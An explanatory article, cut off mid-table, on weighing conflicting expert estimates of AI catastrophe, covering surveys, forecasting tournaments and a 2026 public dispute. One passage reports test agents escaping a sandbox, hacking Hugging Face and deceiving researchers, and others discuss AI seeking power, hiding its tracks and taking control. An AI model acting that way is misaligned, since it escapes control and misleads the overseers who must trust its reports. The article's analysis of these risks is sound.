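# How decision makers should weigh sharply opposed expert judgments about AI catastrophe

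## What do leading AI scientists disagree about?

AI researchers have argued for years about whether their technology could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Some of the field's most eminent scientists put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, while others of similar standing regard the idea as science fiction. Governments have to make rules for AI while the argument goes on, and few of the people writing them can settle it themselves. How they should treat such conflicting advice is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about what to do when experts disagree.

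### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff admit more fear in private than to the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried the text. He expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to PinkNews' *‘More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). His extinction claim was about what developers believe, and he attached no probability to it.

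Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. His worry is about future systems. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* noted that he rates the risk from existing models as low.

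Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's AI institute, joined OpenAI's board. He wrote in a statement that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

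Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as fear of data centers and change, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race to China, not about extinction.

The scientific case against the warning came mainly from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents of AI agents going rogue. He also said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that focuses heavily on AI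 risk. That may be a reason to give less weight to what some of them say, but it doesn't help answer the technical question of whether AI could wipe out humanity.

Forlini describes LeCun as the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that Bengio and Hinton both signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not commit Bengio to a particular probability. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is closer to LeCun's view. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that talk of it does real harm once it dominates public debate.

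A minister or legislator who follows this exchange cannot judge the technical question herself, and the people best placed to judge it for her disagree, including the three who shared a prize for the same work. If she waits for them to agree and Christiano is right, every year without stronger precautions carries a risk of several percent that people permanently lose control of AI. If she slows development and LeCun is right, the slowdown would delay the medical advances that Hinton also expects and add very little safety.

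### What the numbers refer to

People in the field use the shorthand "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The shorthand is loose. Some mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains. Three terms keep these outcomes apart:

- **Extinction** is the death of every human being.
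- An **existential catastrophe** is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI.
- A **global catastrophe** is an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years.

An engineered pandemic that killed one billion of eight billion people in two years would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies then recovered. If AI systems seized permanent control and left everyone alive, the catastrophe would be existential but not global.

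Hubinger's figure is for extinction, while Christiano's figures are for something broader. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the event is catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, after which "most people could die". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", he could mean any of these outcomes.

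An estimate depends on the period it covers as much as on the event it describes. Christiano gave 4 percent for the next year and 15 percent for the next three. A steady 4 percent a year would come to about 11.5 percent over three years, so his figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, to roughly 6 percent in each of the later two years. Hinton gave the BBC his 10 percent for a single decade. A month later he spoke of 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*. The two estimates are consistent, since a longer period can only raise the probability.

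Some risk estimates also depend on what people do. In November, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The press took this as 10 percent, though the phrase could also cover his earlier figure of 4 percent. He said the risk would be well above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as seeing a 50 percent chance of disaster in that case. The 10 and 50 percent figures are compatible. For example, someone who sees a one in five chance of an all-out race, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if it happens and none otherwise, arrives at 10 percent overall.

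### Probabilities for an event that can happen only once

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so a probability for one expresses how strongly a person expects it, not how often it has happened. Comparing it with drawing a ball from an urn gives the probability a definite meaning. An expert who gives existential catastrophe a probability of 20 percent thinks it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 2,000 of the 10,000 balls are red. For an expert who gives it 0.12 percent, 12 of the balls are red.

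The same opinions can be expressed as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The first expert's odds are 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 1 to 4, and the second's are 0.0012 divided by 0.9988, or about 1 to 832. Suppose both learn of an incident that they agree is three times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. This evidence triples both experts' odds. Both have then responded correctly to the same news but remain very far apart, with the first at 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent, and the second at 3 to 832, or 0.36 percent.

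Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia but is not an AI scientist, says "there is a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. Taken literally, that claim of certainty means odds of zero, which no evidence could raise. LeCun is more careful, calling any figure a wild guess and saying only that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

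Hinton agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling. In the *Guardian* interview, he said that his number is meant to convey seriousness and does not predict anything. Nobody would get into a car that had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. Yet he has also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that an answer of only 1 percent would be silly, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Those two remarks are in tension, because if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, ruling out 1 percent takes some further argument.

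Such guesses are hard to check against results. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10 percent should happen. A weather forecaster's calibration can be tested within months, but the test barely works for a single event. If the period in question passes without a catastrophe, the expert who said 0.12 percent will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88 percent, and the one who said 20 percent will have given it 80 percent. A decision maker who had trusted the two equally should then put about 56 percent of her trust in the first. If the catastrophe does happen, the result may come too late to help anyone.

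Forecasters can show that they are well calibrated only on questions that will be answered soon. A superforecaster is a generalist who has made very accurate forecasts in tournaments on short-run questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject, here usually AI, but often has no scored record of forecasts. Neither qualification is quite what a decision maker needs, because the superforecaster has proved a skill on other questions, and the domain expert may understand the technology well without being good at quantifying its consequences.

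### Several disputes inside one number

A single probability of AI catastrophe combines several judgments. For a catastrophe to happen, AI must become, within the period in question, capable enough to overpower people. It must then act against people, either on its own account or for someone who misuses it, and the safeguards must fail. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

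| Step | Worried expert | Skeptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough in the period | 80% | 12% |
| It acts against people | 50% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| **Existential catastrophe** | **20%** | **0.12%** |

The inputs are invented, but they show how differences on individual steps compound. The two experts differ by no more than a factor of seven on any single step, yet their final answers differ by a factor of 167. The probability also depends on how the outcome is defined. If the worried expert thinks one in four such catastrophes would kill everyone, her probability of extinction is 5 percent.

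**Capability and speed.** Christiano's case starts with the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, better algorithms produce better automated researchers, which then find better algorithms. Limited computing power and diminishing returns slow this loop. Christiano thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome them, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. Six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He expects full automation in several months to several years. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He had been influenced partly by hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026),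 in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports LeCun's fullest technical answer, which he gave in Seoul on 12 October. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. In his view, it depends on information it has learned and understands too little of the physical world. He said robots will need an entirely new kind of system that takes in its surroundings and predicts what to do next. He also argued that because progress comes gradually, in many fields, no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over.

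LeCun's exception is a large one because AI research is mostly mathematics and software. Christiano's loop could therefore run in the fields where LeCun grants that AI does more than reproduce. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, since a system that writes excellent code might still be useless outside a computer. Christiano disputes this too, arguing that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

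**Whether AI would act against people.** Hinton argues that AI could harm people without malice, because a system with a goal works out subgoals, and some of these may be bad for people. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) retells his example of a system told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that its makers wanted a better world to live in. Intelligence could therefore make AI safer if its main concern were human well-being, but Hinton says that its main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal it has. Even a benevolent superintelligence might take control because that is how to get things done. Christiano locates the problem in training, where rewarding AI agents for success may teach them to seek power and cover their tracks when doing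 so earns more reward.

Both sides cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a supposedly sealed computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton stresses that the agents worked together and deceived the researchers about what they had done. LeCun says that they did exactly what their operators had asked and that the sandbox was not properly sealed. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a system that does what it was told by means nobody wanted is just what Hinton fears. LeCun attributes the same behavior to a badly built test.

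Hinton also fears that a hostile government or a terrorist could use a powerful AI system to carry out a cyberattack or create a lethal virus. Such misuse does not require the AI to have goals of its own, so a person could reject everything he says about subgoals and still worry about it.

**Whether safeguards would hold.** LeCun is critical of current precautions and says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Christiano also considers the labs' security too weak to stop the theft of their most powerful models, but they disagree about how well safeguards could work. LeCun calls the failures "totally preventable". He says that developers can adjust language models so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards building AI would be safer than building jets. Christiano thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than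 even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Whether the comparison with jets holds depends on the earlier dispute about how fast AI will improve. Aircraft became safe in large part because engineers studied crashes and corrected the designs. If AI improves in small steps, as LeCun expects, early failures will be small too, and developers can learn from them as they can from the Hugging Face hack. Hinton objects that if AI once takes control, people get no second chance. On Christiano's timetable, an irreversible failure could follow an instructive one within months.

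## How large is the disagreement when experts are surveyed?

The scientists who speak to reporters are a small group with strong opinions, so their statements do not show how common each opinion is among people who work on AI. Surveys can show this, but their headline results look just as far apart. In a study published in June 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Around the same time, another panel of experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at about 0.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from how the two groups of researchers defined catastrophe.

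### One million deaths or 800 million

The lower figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public. Participants estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years. The median expert estimate was about 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

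The institute then asked them for estimates under two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08 percent for 2030, 1 percent for 2050 and 2 percent for 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the estimates are 1, 5 and 10 percent. These are about twelve times the slow-progress estimate for 2030 and five times those for 2050 and 2100. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

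In the MIT study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, the experts rated whichever of 24 risks they knew something about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected by 2030, so the points on the top level are the probability of catastrophe. Assuming no new precautions, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 percent, and for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, at 21 percent. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to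 12 percent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

"Catastrophic" is defined much more broadly here than in LEAP. One million deaths are enough, compared with roughly 800 million in LEAP. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counts, even if nobody dies, as does an intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nonetheless reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected a cyberattack to cost more than $100 billion but kill nobody would have added to that figure.

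Readers also cannot add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens, which Saeri and colleagues did not estimate. The categories overlap, since an AI-assisted bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one disaster could easily set off another.

LEAP's members gave much higher probabilities for less severe events. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15 percent by 2031, a rough figure because the product of two medians need not be anybody's actual opinion. It is still about 50 times the probability the same panel gave for a global catastrophe by 2030.

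MIT's highest figure, 21.5 percent, is about 72 times LEAP's 0.3 percent. If the threshold accounts for a factor of 50, a factor of about 1.4 remains. The remainder is probably somewhat larger, because fifty deaths is a much lower bar than a million, and LEAP's question covered any AI-driven event while the 21.5 percent is for a single risk. But MIT's experts could count damage to democracy or privacy, and they had to assume that nobody takes new precautions. With precautions, their highest figure is slightly below LEAP's 15 percent. The two panels may well disagree, but by far less than the difference between 0.3 and 21.5 percent suggests.

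### Safety leaders and ordinary researchers

Other surveys cover outcomes in which humanity loses its future, whatever the death toll. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on extinction risks and AI safety, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median answer was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

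The question did not mention AI, so these figures also include nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another took the word to mean a future in which few or no human values survive.

The best-known evidence about ordinary AI researchers is older. It comes from an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, which 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues answered. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in *FAQ* (2025) that each respondent was randomly given one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent when the cause could be any future AI advances, 10 percent when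 it was limited to people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5 percent when it was any AI advances within the next 100 years. A separate question, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, produced a median of 5 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. In October her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". Even these results would show what researchers thought before most of the progress that now alarms people like Christiano.

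A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Another 4 percent mentioned alignment and control, and 1 percent disempowerment, so at most about 8 percent named anything close to the catastrophes in the other surveys.

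Karanam sees this as a corrective to media hype about extinction. It shows what researchers are concerned about, but it does not conflict with a median estimate of 5 percent. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and is certain that AI will spread misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as her greatest worry. Similarly, in the MIT study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when those who knew the subject rated its severity.

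Researchers have also said how fast they think AI should develop. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent were in favor. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The two results do not establish a trend, because someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting to slow down. Wanting to slow down also does not show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is. One researcher may consider a 1 percent chance high enough to justify slowing down, and another may be concerned mainly about jobs.

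| Survey | Who and when | What they estimated or answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| LEAP Wave 9, lower threshold | The same | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
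| MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk specialists, September–November 2025 | Each of 24 risks causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm by 2030, without new precautions | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks, highest 21.5% |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 AI safety and extinction-risk leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
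| AI Impacts, Grace | 2,778 AI authors, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| UCL, Karanam | 3,718 answers from AI researchers, published 2025 | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |

### Do such surveys exaggerate the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them take the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and so promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything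 would exist. Those answers apply only if such machines are built, so a researcher who doubts that they will be could put the overall risk much lower.

A second worry is that people who fear AI are more willing to spend time on a survey about it. Grace has a good deal of evidence against this. Her team wrote to every author they could reach and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent took part, compared with 4 percent in the UCL survey. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few could have quit over the extinction questions. Half of the respondents had read about everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction.

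Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed AI safety researchers cannot have produced that number.

People like Dietterich, who decline to take part because they reject the premise, are harder to count. Grace suggests from a tiny poll that they might make up a tenth of non-respondents, or about 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If all of them had answered zero, and the other non-respondents had answered much as the respondents did, the median for everyone invited would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers Grace received, which was still 5 percent. Such refusals would have to be far more common than she suggests to change the median.

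None of this answers Dietterich's complaint about the questions, and Grace concedes part of it. She says it is unclear what respondents had in mind when they answered, and some wrote in outcomes other than extinction. A headline that reports their answers as "a 5 percent risk of extinction" therefore overstates what they said. She also calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and defends the survey mainly as a refutation of the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. That defense hardly depends on whether the median is 5 percent or 3 percent.

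This criticism applies more strongly to the MIT panel. Experts could nominate themselves through a public form, and they rated only risks in their own fields, where Saeri and colleagues suspect concern may be especially high. They also note that their specialists have no record of accurate forecasting. The answer format may also have raised the numbers, since an expert with no firm view who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would have given catastrophe 20 percent.

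### Where the rest of the spread comes from

The time horizon has the next largest effect after the threshold. LEAP's median estimate rises about seventeenfold between 2030 and 2100. The safety leaders' 25 percent is 83 times LEAP's figure for 2030 but only five times its figure for 2100, which is the date the leaders were asked about. The horizon does not explain the difference between LEAP and MIT, since both give figures for roughly the next five years.

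Survey answers also depend on wording. AI Impacts respondents who were asked about AI destroying humanity in general gave a median probability of 5 percent, while those asked about this happening through a loss of human control gave 10 percent. Specifying a mechanism apparently doubled the estimate, even though the general outcome includes the specific one and so must be at least as likely.

Research connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament found a much larger effect. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the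 subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. She also knows of only one such experiment. Her reply is reasonable for a median of 5 percent but weaker for the very low estimates, because a skeptic who means "almost no chance" may not have a settled opinion on whether that is one in a thousand or one in a million.

People reporting a survey can misstate its results even when the question is clear. After LEAP launched, critics noticed that its report presented 23 percent as the probability of a rapid-progress world by 2030. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* explain that the panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world most resembled that scenario. The institute corrected the text. The two measures differ because an expert could expect 23 percent of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario while being quite sure that they were wrong.

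The choice between mean and median has a smaller effect, though it always matters when a few people give very high answers. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth expert says 60 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is nearly 7 percent. Among the safety leaders, the mean is about 1.4 times the median. MIT published means and LEAP published medians, which could account for much of the remaining 1.4-fold difference between their results.

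The two surveys also sampled different people. The safety leaders and the AI Impacts respondents answered nearly the same question, but the leaders' median was 25 percent and the respondents' was 5 percent. The leaders' figure includes causes other than AI. LEAP's median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI in a world of rapid progress, and if the same share applied to the leaders' answers, about 17 percent would remain. Some of the difference could also come from the two and a half years between the surveys. But selection probably explains the largest part, since people seldom devote their careers to preventing a disaster whose risk they consider negligible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group close to the AI safety community, in which three-quarters put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes above 10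 percent.

These groups also expect powerful AI sooner. The median safety leader gives an even chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 among LEAP's experts, for a somewhat different milestone. The difference in timelines explains only part of the gap in risk estimates. When LEAP's experts assume rapid progress, their median risk estimate for 2100 doubles from 5 to 10 percent, still well below 25 percent. Among the safety leaders, those who expect powerful AI sooner give only slightly higher risks (the correlation between expected arrival year and risk is -0.25).

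### When everyone answers the same question

The surveys show more agreement about serious harm than about the end of humanity. Superforecasters, the most skeptical group in many arguments about extinction, gave LEAP's lower-threshold event a 70 percent chance, compared with the experts' 62 percent. In the MIT study, expected harm also clustered around the middle of the scale, while experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Several LEAP forecasters said serious harm need not lead to catastrophe because they expect early disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity, though others doubt this.

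The clearest measurement of the remaining disagreement comes from a small study in which both sides answered the same question, with the same definition and deadline. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes 22 participants, whom the organizers brought together because they disagreed. They estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group, all domain experts, estimated 20 percent, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, estimated 0.12 percent.

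Everyone was given the same threshold, time horizon and wording, so these cannot explain the 167-fold difference between the two groups. The organizers chose people from opposite camps, so the difference is a poor guide to how much two randomly chosen experts would disagree. The shared definition of catastrophe may also hide some of the disagreement, because it excludes one of the outcomes that worried experts fear most, in which AI systems take permanent control but leave billions of people alive in a working economy.

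## Why has argument between the two sides not closed the gap?

The two groups gave their estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent after arguing with each other for eight weeks. That study was a second attempt, following a much larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute had run a year earlier. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds about AI.

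### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. One of its aims, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts. There were 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts on AI or other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* has these two numbers the other way round.)

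Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's work. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

Rewarding accuracy was difficult because the outcomes of some questions would not be known until 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, for the long-run questions. They also gave prizes for well-written reasons, especially those that helped other people forecast better. Participants therefore had a financial incentive both to understand the other side and to persuade it.

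*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports both groups' median estimates after four months of discussion. The AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and of extinction at 3 percent, while the superforecasters put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent. The experts' estimates were still about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction, and neither group had persuaded the other much.

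The two groups often agreed about the near future of AI. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small gap compared with their disagreement over extinction. The two groups were also about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

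Readers of the results doubted that the tournament had been a fair test of argument. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had probably never encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that they had a dozen other questions to answer. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant said that team discussion had dwindled.

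### Eight weeks on one question

The 2023 study was partly a response to these complaints. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "skeptics" from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had given AI extinction less than a 1 percent chance and explained their reasoning well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also paid for the study, recommended many of them.

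The skeptics read an agreed set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarize each other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

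The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. This narrowed the gap by a fifth in percentage points, but the skeptics' arguments had little to do with it. The concerned group had eleven members, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. It would have stayed at 25 percent if the participant in that position had not moved to 20. That participant moved because people in a position to act took AI risk more seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4, than the participant had expected.

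Five others in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and nobody raised one. Two of the five cited the growing political response too, including one who went from 60 to 30 percent. One had found that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected. Another had shifted some probability to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, which changes the kind of disaster expected more than the amount of danger.

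Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Some responded to argument. One went from 0.4 to 1.1 percent after thinking about a period in which AI would have growing control over people without yet being clearly superior to them. Another realized they had about an even chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. A forecast you expect to raise is already too low, so this person multiplied theirs by ten, and later by ten again, which brought it to 0.0001 percent.

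### Too little engagement, or too little knowledge?

The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments. At the end of the study, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own position. Skeptics could explain why AI systems might seek power, and concerned participants could explain why killing every last person is hard. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from a failure to listen, which more time and better moderation should have helped fix.

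Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the explanation in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because summarizing an argument takes fairly little understanding of it, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. The organizers had also picked skeptics who had kept their forecasts low throughout the tournament, so the selection probably left out anyone the arguments easily persuaded.

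A related explanation is that skeptics lack information. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This is the general form of Hinton's worry about subgoals. Field also found that the experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

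Concern may lead experts to read the safety literature rather than the reverse, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to study it. The correlation between the two therefore does not show that skeptics would worry more if they read more. In Field's survey, many experts were concerned without knowing the vocabulary. 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 57 percent of those surveyed must have agreed without having heard of instrumental convergence. And the AI Impacts respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk as the full sample.

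The 2023 study comes closer to a test, because it familiarized skeptics with the arguments. After eighty hours, their median estimate had moved by 0.02 percentage points. This is good evidence that ignorance does not explain the views of committed skeptics with a talent for forecasting. It is weaker evidence about machine-learning researchers who have never considered the question. A test for them would give the reading to a random half of a large group of researchers and compare their answers with those of the other half.

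### What the two sides expect from AI

The participants' other forecasts show that expecting slower AI progress explains the skeptics' position only in a particular sense.

| Forecast | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
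| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| A severe AI-caused outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The same, at any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

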